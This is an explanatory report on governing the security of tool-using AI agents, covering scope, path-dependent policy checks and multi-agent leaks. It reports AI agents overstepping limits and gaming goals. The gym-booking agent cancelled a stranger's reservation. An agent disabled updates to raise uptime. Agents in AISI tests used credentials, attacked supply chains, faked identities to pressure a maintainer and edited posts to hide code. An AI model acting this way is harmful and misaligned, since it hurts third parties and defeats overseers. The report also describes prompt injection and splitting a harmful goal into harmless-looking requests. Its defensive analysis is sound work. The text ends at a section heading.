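# Security governance of AI agents that divide goals into subtasks and use tools

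## What an agent does with a goal, and why this concerns security

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. A tool is any outside software the agent can operate, such as a database, a web search, an email account or a program that runs code. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), current agents generally combine a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with software called scaffolding that supports planning, memory and tool use.

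Security governance of an agent means deciding which actions it may take, who must approve them and who monitors them. Its purpose is to prevent data leaks and unauthorized system changes, and to ensure that someone is accountable when either happens. Restrictions can also limit the agent's usefulness. Removing all its tools, for example, would prevent leaks but also stop it from completing tasks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the aim as balancing the highest possible rate of completed tasks against the legal, reputational and data-breach costs of running the agent.

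*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early paper on the subject by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, published by OpenAI in 2023, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its goals are harder, its surroundings are more complex, it copes better with the unexpected, and it needs less supervision. The paper proposes seven practices, including limits on what the agent can do, human approval for some actions, monitoring, and a reliable way to stop the agent. It presents these as building blocks and leaves many questions open. According to the paper, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks at the time.

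### From the goal to the finished task

Suppose a manager gives a company's agent the goal "Prepare the quarterly sales report and send it to the board." This example is modeled on one that Kaptein and colleagues use.

The language model receives the request as text, together with a description of the available tools and any standing instructions from the company. It then plans to collect the sales, check them against the accounts, compare prices with competitors', draw charts, and send the result. Each intermediate result in the plan is a *subgoal*, each piece of work to reach one is a *subtask*, and dividing the goal into these pieces is called *decomposition*.

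A language model can only produce text, so it queries a database through a *tool call*, a written request to outside software, in this case for all orders between July and September. The scaffolding passes the request on and adds the result to what the model reads before its next step. If the result is incomplete, the model may revise the plan and query a second database. The agent keeps reading what has happened so far, choosing an action and carrying it out until the model's output marks the task as complete or the agent reaches a limit on time or computation.

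In some rounds, the agent hands a subtask to another agent, called a *subagent*, which runs its own loop and makes its own choices. *Delegation* means handing over the subtask along with the access it needs. People delegate to agents in the same sense when they give them a task.

An agent "decides" something only in the sense that the model's output, rather than a person or a line of code, determines the next step. That output varies, so the same request may lead the agent to read the customer records on Monday but not on Tuesday. The number of steps varies too. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks that took a handful of steps and others that took thousands. An agent's *execution path* is the ordered series of steps it took on one task, with the input and output of each.

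A chatbot with the same request would write a draft or explain how to compile one. The manager would read it, correct it and send it personally. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing systems with little agency as those that only aid human decisions or produce outputs without acting in the world. The distinction matters for security because it affects how far a mistake can spread. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe that many failures of a standalone language model go no further than the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. In an agent, another program repeatedly acts on it. A misleading input can change the model's reasoning, the altered reasoning can lead to a tool call, the call can change a file or a database, and the agent may later treat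 the changed file as fact.

Companies also automated their quarterly reports long before there were agents. A conventional script queries the same tables in the same order, fills in a template and mails it to a fixed list. It too acts without anyone reading its output first, so the absence of a reader cannot be the whole difference. What protects the company is that an auditor can read the script before it runs and know every step it will take. With an agent, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, there is no single behaviour to verify in advance, because the choice of tools, their order and the exact content of each request arise only while the task is running. (For a report that never changes, the script is probably still the better choice. An agent is worth its risks where nobody can write the steps down beforehand.)

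### What the manager decided and what the agent decided

On one run, the agent takes the five steps below.

| Step | What the agent does | What the manager's request settled | What the agent settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads customer records | The report covers sales in one quarter | Whether to open customer records at all, which customers, which details |
| 2 | Queries the finance database | The same quarter | Which tables to read and which figures count as sales |
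| 3 | Searches the web for competitors' prices | Nothing | Whether the report needs a comparison, which sites to read, which words to type into the search |
| 4 | Hands the charts to a subagent | Nothing | Whether to delegate, and which data to pass on |
| 5 | Sends an email | The report goes to the board | The addresses, the wording, the attachments and the moment of sending |

The manager specified the kind of document, the period and the recipients, and the agent chose everything in the last column. Most of those choices are harmless and some are good, since a board may well want to see competitors' prices. But a company normally reserves several of them for particular people. For example, someone in the finance department decides who sees unpublished accounts. The words typed into a search engine go to another company, and an attachment containing customers' names cannot be retrieved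 once the email has been sent.

The operator's technical staff gave the agent the account that opens the customer records in step 1, perhaps months earlier and for a different purpose. The manager asked for a report without mentioning customers. Neither considered whether the report needed these records, so the agent had access to them, but nobody had authorised their use for this task. The *scope* of a task is the set of actions, data and systems that the responsible people have authorised for it, and an agent's accounts often give it access to much more. *Least privilege*, an old rule of computer security, reduces this excess by giving a person or program only the access its work requires.

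The table also shows how little of the work anyone saw. The manager saw only the request and, if the agent sent a copy, the report. The database may have logged a query and the mail server a message, but the subagent's work may have left no trace. Whether anyone could have seen step 3 before step 5 made it irreversible depends on what was set up beforehand: a record of the steps, a person or program to watch it, and perhaps an *approval point*, a step at which the agent must stop until a person allows it to continue.

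Suppose, finally, that the email went to a former board member. Shavit and colleagues use an example to show how blame for such a mistake is spread among several parties. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The company behind the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the assistant could have required approval before it acted, the user could have made the purchases himself, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Because each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they exclude the AI system itself from that role.

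For each step in the table, a company needs to establish who authorised it, who could have seen it, and who answers for it. With human staff, companies know much of this from habit, because an analyst who opens the accounts has a name, a manager and a sense of what she shouldn't look into. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that rules that rely on those facts do not always carry over to agents.

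In this report, the *developer* is the organisation that builds the model or the agent, the *operator* is the organisation that deploys it, and the *user* is the person who gives it a task. In the example, an AI company is the developer, the manager's employer is the operator and the manager is the user. Shavit and colleagues use almost the same division (model developer, system deployer and user), but they count a firm that builds an agent on another company's model as a deployer, while this report counts it as a developer. An organisation can hold two of these roles or share one with another organisation.

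The example illustrates two problems that have established names in computer security. If the agent is allowed to see the finance database but the manager is not, the manager can get data through the report that he could not get directly. The agent is then a *confused deputy*, a program that has more access than its caller and misuses that access on the caller's behalf. This can happen without any harmful intent if the permissions are badly set. The second problem can arise at step 3, because a web page with competitors' prices may also contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to forward its data to an outside address. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material that the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is possible because the manager's request and the web page both reach the model as text.

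### How long a task an agent can complete

A person can check five steps by hand. Longer tasks involve more choices that nobody sees, so agents become harder to govern as the tasks they can handle get longer.

The latest figures from real work come from OpenAI, which measures agents on its own research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% for tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

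Tests on prepared tasks give longer times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When asked to design new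 evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

The gap between the two kinds of measurement is clearest at a stricter standard, 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads four hours off METR's chart for Mythos Preview at that standard, compared with about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the agents' favour) and nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures. It takes its human times from skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project would often finish much sooner. METR's tasks are also well specified and a program can score them, which is seldom true of office work, including the quarterly report.

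The benchmark figures are imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as times ordinarily vary between people. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

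An operator in late 2026 can therefore expect agents to take on tasks that would take a person several hours, and to fail at half or more of such tasks in real work. Even a failed run has read records and may have sent messages, which a success rate does not count. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they leave less time to step in than a person doing the same task would. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The later choices in such a task depend on what the earlier ones uncovered, so a user could not have approved them at the start.

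## Tracing the steps to find harm that no single step shows

The agent that prepares the sales report reads customer records in its first step and sends an email in its last. The company has good reason to allow both, since the report needs sales data and has to reach the board. But if the email sends customers' names outside the company, the two permitted steps together leak data. The database checks that the agent's account may read the records and the mail server checks that it may send email, but neither check covers what the agent read before it wrote the email.

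Permissions of this kind determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which of the data it has already read may go into the request, or to whom. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *The Claws in Plain Sight* as a gap between access and authorization. For instance, an agent may properly use a customer's postal address to arrange a delivery, but has no reason to include it in a product-support request. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), controls on single steps are less effective against disclosure through combined outputs than against any other kind of privacy failure in agents.

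Leaks are one case of a wider problem. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the company's policy. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the limit for one purchase, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. In an insurance example, a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check, and the customer gets an automatic quote. In a third example, a rule escalates any case with three or more irregularities. One case has four, but three steps each remove one for a reason that is defensible on its own, so the rule finds only one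 and doesn't escalate the case.

Kurady and colleagues accept that running every check at the very end works for a single quantity, but when several quantities become final at different steps, no single position suits them all. The purchases also need a running total that no step keeps, and the irregularities need a recount from the original documents. The paper uses constructed examples and does not measure how often such cases occur. Its central claim hardly depends on that measurement, because a check that receives only one purchase cannot compute the day's total, however accurate the check is.

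### A score that depends on the path

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. They sort the steps of an execution path into three types:

- A *stochastic* step is a call to a language model, whose output varies and whose input earlier steps may have changed.
- A *deterministic* step is a call to a tool in a fixed format, such as a database query. What matters is which data it reads, changes or sends.
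- A *composite* step is a delegation to a subagent, which produces a path of its own.

In the sales report, the model's choice of a query is a stochastic step, running the query is a deterministic step, and handing the charts to a subagent is a composite step. A person's approval is also a step in the path, so a later rule can check for it.

A *policy* is a function that the operator's software evaluates before the agent acts:

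π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner. P is the path so far. s is the proposed action, including its input but not its output, which does not exist yet. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the operator's agents, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that s would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always give the same probability, so that an auditor can recompute any decision.

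An operator will have many policies, and the framework combines them into one score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

For each policy, 1 − π is the chance that the action does not violate it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these chances together, which gives the chance that the action violates none of the policies. Subtracting the product from 1 gives v, the chance of at least one violation. The software compares v with thresholds that the operator has chosen, then lets the action through, pauses the task (to ask a person, for example), or blocks the action and ends the task. Most policies need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, the number of steps, and whether anyone has given approval, so the software does not have to reread the whole path each time.

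### Why prompts and permissions are not enough

Many operators rely on a written instruction such as "never email customer data". The model reads this instruction in its prompt, which makes a leak less likely. But no software checks the model's actions against a policy, so nothing stops the email if the model proposes it anyway. Kaptein and colleagues therefore do not count prompts as enforcement.

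Dong and colleagues tested how well written rules prevent disclosure in 120 trials with invented customer profiles. Each trial used a document containing some degree of pressure to include data that the rules withheld. The share of trials with a disclosure fell from 66.7% under the weakest privacy instruction to 26.7% under the strongest. Under the strongest, two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while three Claude configurations still disclosed data in 8 of 18 trials. An instruction that holds for one model may therefore fail for another, though the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because every document applied pressure. Models that can recognise private data may still leak it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models identified sensitive content correctly 98% of the time and leaked it in about a third of interactions.

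In the framework, access control is a policy that enforces a list of allowed action types for each agent, returning 0 if the type of action is on the list and 1 if it is not. The result doesn't depend on the path, the content of the request or the shared record, so the policy returns the same value for an email whether the agent sends it before or after reading the customer records.

An access restriction can prevent a harmful combination of steps by blocking one of them entirely. Kaptein and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no access restriction can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. An operator who removes the agent's ability to email outside the company prevents every leak by email, including this one, but also prevents the agent from sending the report to directors who use outside addresses. This rule is stricter than the company wants,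 though it is sometimes the sensible choice, especially where a subtask does not need the tool anyway. Only a rule that depends on earlier steps can forbid the harmful combination and still allow each step separately.

### The email to the board, scored

Suppose the operator labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive) and gives customer records a 3. It adopts two of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe. The leak policy returns the highest label on any data the agent has read, divided by 4, for an action that sends data outside the company, and 0 for any other action. The step-limit policy returns the number of steps used divided by the number allowed.

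The agent has read the customer records and used 20 of its 100 steps when it proposes an email to an outside director. The leak policy gives a score of 3/4, or 0.75, and the step limit gives 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. If the agent had prepared the same report from public figures, the leak policy would give 0 and the combined score would be 1 − (1 × 0.8) = 0.2.

| | Agent has read customer records | Agent has read only public data |
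|---|---|---|
| Leak policy | 0.75 | 0 |
| Step-limit policy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Access control | Permits the email | Permits the email |

The tool, the account and the address are the same in both columns. With a threshold of 0.5 for human approval, someone at the company would have to review the risky email but not the harmless one.

### What the score gets wrong

The example works partly because of the numbers chosen. An agent that has used 20 of 100 steps has not broken the limit and cannot break it with its next email, so the 0.2 measures how much of the allowance is gone, and calling it a probability is misleading. After 90 steps, an email containing only public data scores 0.9, more than the leak scored at step 20. A threshold strict enough to block the leak would then also block every harmless email towards the end of a long task. A yes-or-no limit, which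 returns 0 until the agent reaches step 100, avoids this. The leak policy is crude too, because its score depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains, so a note to reschedule the board meeting would get the same 0.75.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the policies are independent, meaning that violating one doesn't change the chance of violating another. With scores of 0.75 and 0.2, the true chance of at least one violation could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 0.95. The error grows with the number of policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to about 0.65, but if all ten respond to the same fact, the true chance is 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can block an action that no single policy would block. They advise operators to run a new policy for a while, logging its scores without acting on them.

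A larger difficulty is that nobody has shown that the scores match real violation rates. If the scores were calibrated, about 70% of the actions rated 0.7 would turn out to be violations. The paper reports no experiment, and the existing product it describes, from the company Kyvvu, uses the scores as indicators of severity. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem because it requires many execution paths in which people have marked the violations.

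Such a collection may be hard to build. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed in only 65% to 74% of cases on whether an agent had complied with policy. The automatic evaluators agreed less with the human labels (0.595 to 0.672 on the study's measure of agreement) than a program that always answers "compliant" would have (0.688). The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition that software can check against individual recorded events. For now, an operator is probably better off using such yes-or-no rules, and using a combined score only to decide which actions to look at first.

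The framework also has a flaw in how it adds up risk across tasks, because a leak that the software prevents can add more to the total than one that happens. Kaptein and colleagues cap total expected violations at a fixed budget, and each task adds its score at the last step. Suppose the operator blocks only actions above 0.9, so the email with customer data goes out at 0.8. The agent then saves a copy of the report in an internal folder and finishes. The leak policy returns 0 for that last step because saving the copy sends nothing outside, the step limit returns 0.21, and the task counts as 0.21. If the software had blocked the email, the task would have ended there and counted as 0.8.

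A policy returns the chance that the next action is a violation, so an earlier violation no longer counts in the score once a harmless action follows. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the last score already reflects the whole path because every policy takes the path as an input, but a policy uses that input to judge the next action. An operator can fix the problem by keeping the highest score of any step the agent carried out, or by permanently recording each suspected violation.

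### Rules about earlier steps, tested

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, which Kaptein and colleagues do not, though it uses yes-or-no rules without probabilities. Its software, FORGE, runs outside the agent and checks each proposed action against the history before the action takes effect.

One test used a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and side effects. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database, and approval from an earlier session did not count. When the rule was only in the prompt, agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs, and every run broke the rule. With FORGE, they made none. The system reached the right answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE, so an operator who checked only the answers would have missed the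 violations. Runs averaged 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without.

Task completion fell much further in another test, on office tasks that included attempts to manipulate the agent. Under FORGE's rules about where data came from, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 62.5% of the harmless tasks, compared with 83.7% without the rules. Under a stricter rule, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted material, it completed only 33.2%. On airline customer-service tasks with newer models, however, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. The results probably differ because the airline's rules describe how to do the job correctly. A blocked action there was usually a mistake, and the agent could correct it because FORGE returns the reason for a refusal. In the office tasks, the rules also blocked actions that the user needed.

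FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through FORGE. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that can run code. Such an agent could write a short program that reads the customer records and sends the email, and the path might show only one step, "ran a program". The operator would have to run the code in an environment that reports each operation inside it, or disable code execution for that task.

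### Harm spread across several agents

The steps that cause harm can also be split between agents. Suppose that one department of a bank advises a company on a secret takeover while another trades shares. The law and the bank's own rules require an *information barrier* between them, which keeps what the advisers know from the traders. An agent working for the advisers reads the takeover documents and saves a summary in a shared folder. An agent working for the traders searches the same folder and uses the summary in a recommendation to buy shares. Someone who reads either agent's path alone finds nothing wrong, because both agents opened files they were allowed to open, the summary was saved inside the bank, and writing recommendations is the traders' agent's job.

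This is why the policy function includes the shared record Σ. When the advisers' agent opens the takeover documents, the software records which side of the barrier they belong to. If the traders' agent then proposes to read material from that side, the barrier policy returns 1 and the software can block the action. The summary has to inherit the label of the documents it came from, or the software will treat it as an ordinary file. Kaptein and colleagues leave open exactly what should pass from one agent's path to another's when an agent delegates work, but they suggest including at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels. In Kyvvu's product, the shared record can also lag slightly when many agents run at once, so a fast agent might open the summary before the label arrives.

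When several agents work at the same time, an event that appears earlier in the log may have had no influence on a later one. For example, a log may show one agent reading a secret file before another sends an email, even though the second agent never received anything from the first. Palumbo and colleagues therefore replace the single ordered path with a graph that links each event to the earlier events that could have influenced it. A rule can then block an external email if any chain of links, through any number of agents, leads back to a sensitive file. The rule can block harmless emails if the graph has unnecessary links, and it can miss a leak if a link is missing. *SARC* (2026), a later governance framework, treats such path rules as compatible with its own approach, which adds records of which agent was responsible for each step.

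Agents can also together reveal private information that none of them holds alone. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents one harmless table, such as customer numbers matched with names or with purchases. Another agent questioned them in turn and combined the answers to infer, for example, that a named customer was worried about his heart. When the agents judged each question alone, two of the three models tested blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents shared a record of the questions and any one of them could refuse, they blocked 86% to 90%, and 66% to 70% of the harmless requests still succeeded. The questioning agent received a correct plan in advance, so the test shows what a well-prepared attacker could learn. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026)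 shows theoretically that limiting what each agent in a chain reveals does not by itself limit what the whole chain reveals.

The opposite failure is just as possible, where a fact does not reach the agent that needs it. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents check new bank customers, a job in which a single finding may oblige the bank to freeze an account. A lone agent kept every relevant fact it found. When the work passed through a fixed series of agents, each of which saw only the previous one's summary, a mid-sized open model lost 9 of 16 such facts. With a coordinating agent and subagents, it lost 22 of 26. A stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, lost 1 of 30 in the fixed series and 1 of 18 with the coordinating agent. Some of the lost facts were warnings, so the bank would have missed a risk, and others cleared the customer, so it would have raised a false alarm. The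 samples are small, and both models failed nearly all the tasks as a whole, so the exact rates matter less than the way facts get lost between agents.

A human reviewer who reads only the final summary cannot see what earlier summaries left out. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an underwriter who approves an application because four of the five facts that mattered were lost along the way, even though each summary was faithful to the one before it. The only reliable check is to compare the decision with the original documents, which can take almost as much work as making the decision by hand.

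### How small risks add up

Some harm comes from a single, unlikely bad step. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 0.1% chance of acting outside the task's scope at each step, and that the steps are independent. About 39% of 500-step tasks would then contain at least one out-of-scope action (1 − 0.999^500), compared with about 2% of 20-step tasks. To reduce the risk for 500 steps to 1%, the operator would need to lower the rate to about 1 in 50,000 per step.

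This is the formula for v with steps in place of policies, and it also assumes independence. The steps of a real task are often not independent. An agent that misreads its goal at the start may take 50 out-of-scope actions in a row, each following sensibly from the last. If all out-of-scope actions came in such runs, the same average rate would mean that 1% of tasks contained 50 each and the rest contained none. An operator who knows only the average can conclude only that between 0.1% and 50% of tasks are affected.

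The rate can also change during the task. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) notes that a long history can gradually change an agent's behaviour without any attack. If so, step 400 is riskier than step 4, and a rate measured on short tests is too low for long tasks. A refusal from software such as FORGE can lower the rate, since the agent may then correct its course.

How an operator should look for out-of-scope actions depends on whether they cluster in a few tasks. If one step in 1,000 is out of scope, an operator that runs 1,000 tasks of 500 steps a day should expect about 500 such actions a day, clustered or not. If they are scattered independently, a reviewer who reads ten random tasks is almost certain to find one. If they are concentrated in 1% of tasks, the same reviewer has roughly a 10% chance of seeing any. Random sampling therefore works badly for the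 failures in which an agent does the most damage in one task, so operators need checks that run on every task to catch them.

### Who needs to see the whole sequence

Everything above assumes that the person who set the goal meant well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents malicious users dividing a harmful goal into requests that each looked legitimate alone. Checking each request separately fails for the same reason as checking each $90 purchase.

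In an honest company, the operator is best placed to see the whole sequence, because it runs the scaffolding, owns the accounts and can connect the database query to the email. It must also be able to link the steps of its different agents, or it will miss the bank's problem. An operator that buys a finished agent from another company may receive only a log afterwards, which lets it detect a leak but not prevent one. This is a good reason to agree on access to the steps before signing the contract.

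If the operator or the user has the harmful goal, the operator's records are no protection. The developer may be the only other party that sees the requests, and it has to connect them across sessions and accounts to recognise their combined purpose. If the requests are spread across several developers' models, no single developer has a complete record of them. Anthropic writes that it can see only the use of its own model, Claude, and calls for companies to share information about threats.

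A monitor that can see every step also holds all the data an attacker would want to steal. Kaptein and colleagues suggest restricting access to the content of each step more tightly than access to facts about it, such as its type and sensitivity level. Those facts are enough for many of the rules above, and checking the email to the board required only two numbers. They are probably not enough to recognise a harmful goal behind harmless-looking requests, because the evidence is in the content of the requests.

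The agent should not be able to change these records, and arguably should not be able to read them. The framework assumes that agents do not plan their steps to stay below the thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile. An agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules could learn to divide its work into steps that each score low.

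## Setting the goal and its limits

An agent can choose a harmful subgoal even when the user means well and nobody has tampered with the material it reads. Attackers can also plant subgoals, but the cases in this section involved no attacker. The agents were pursuing the goal they were given, and the problems came from the goal's content, its omissions, or obstacles to achieving it.

### How an agent arrives at a subgoal nobody wanted

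The goal often leaves out something the user took for granted, such as whether the agent could open the customer records for the sales report. An analyst who was unsure would probably ask someone, but an agent may go ahead without asking.

In other cases, an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies only the wording of its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. The uptime figure improves because reboots count as downtime, but the company wanted uptime so that people could rely on the system, and a system without updates is easier to break into. The agencies call this *specification gaming*, which means using a shortcut or loophole to achieve an objective technically while going against its intention.

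The behaviour doesn't require cunning, although its name suggests it. The goal is to maximise one quantity, which updates lower, and security isn't part of the goal. A model that can explain why updates matter may still produce this plan. Adding "and keep the system secure" would help a little, but the agent would still have to decide how much downtime security is worth. A safer goal would be "Keep the system available outside the Sunday maintenance window, install security updates within seven days, and do not change the update settings." This version sets a level to reach instead of a quantity to maximise, so the agent gains nothing by skipping an update.

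An obstacle can also make an unauthorised route the easiest one. Suppose the finance database refuses the report agent's query. The agent could ask the manager and wait, or it could use a colleague's password that it found in a shared folder and finish in a minute. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model did something similar when OpenAI tested it on simulated coding work. It extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another case it modified a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. Agents are useful largely because they work around errors such as a missing file or a failed download. A refusal reaches the model as text, much as these errors do, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat it differently.

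### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular morning gym class. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) describes him as an employee of an Australian AI company. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book him into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym allowed.

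*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Andrew, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. It cancelled the booking of the first person on the waitlist, then told Andrew that it had "tested" the flaw this way and that he was now third.

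Andrew asked the agent to undo the change. According to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*, the agent replied, "Bad news, I can't add them back." Fakti's *AI Out of Control* reports that the stranger would have to rejoin the waitlist at the back. Anthropic declined to comment and the software company would not discuss specific security matters, so the public account comes mainly from what Andrew told ABC News.

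The person harmed was another gym member, who had no part in the task and lost first place in the queue. Andrew gained one place. Removing any one of the three people ahead of him would have had the same effect, so the agent would have had to remove all three to put him at the top this way.

ASD (2026) discussed the case the next day as an example of goal misalignment, and said the removal achieved the task in an unintended way that the user had not explicitly approved. All the causes above played a part. Andrew's request did not mention other members, removing one of them did move him up, and the waitlist was an obstacle that the software flaw made easy to get around. He had also asked only whether the move was possible. The agent could have described the missing check without using it, but it tested the flaw on a live booking, and that test removed the other member. By then, Andrew knew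 that the agent had bypassed one of the gym's rules, and he asked for more without setting a limit.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found much more serious behaviour in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

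In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software that the target installs. To get malicious code into a public open-source project, the agent needed approval from the volunteer who maintained it, so it created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Each of these subgoals served the one before it, and the task had mentioned none of them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

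AISI identifies several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. Almost all of the internet was on neither list, and the prompt did not specify how the agents could use the internet access that AISI had provided for downloading tools.

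In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the classifiers off but this time in a simulation that included imitation internet targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

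### What the rates do not show

None of these figures is an estimate of how often an office agent will exceed its scope. The agents' task was to hack something, they had no filters, and many of them faced a problem they could not easily solve. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts in the September test. That summary may have made an unusual route more attractive. At the time of its July incident, AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

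The July figure of 10 in 122 runs is an unreliable rate even for the test itself, because it combines models with different results and runs that were not independent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

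OpenAI's own testing ranks two of the models in the opposite order from AISI's. In the simulated coding work described by Socket, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, and it claims that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true, because most coding tasks have a legitimate solution and an agent seldom needs to consider anything else, whereas AISI tested what agents do when the legitimate routes seem closed. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that ranks well in one test will stay in scope on every kind of task.

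The coding tasks are closer to ordinary work, and Astra had about one serious flag per 1,600 of them. At that rate, a company running 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about four a week. This estimate assumes that the company's tasks resemble OpenAI's and that OpenAI's checks caught every serious case, and neither assumption is certain.

A newer AISI test, from December 2026, measured whether agents could take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents were assigned to break in, so the result doesn't show whether these models respect a scope. It does suggest that operators can rely less than before on technical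 obstacles that happen to be in an agent's way, because the easiest route for a newer agent may be a flaw that an older one would never have found.

### Writing the scope of a task

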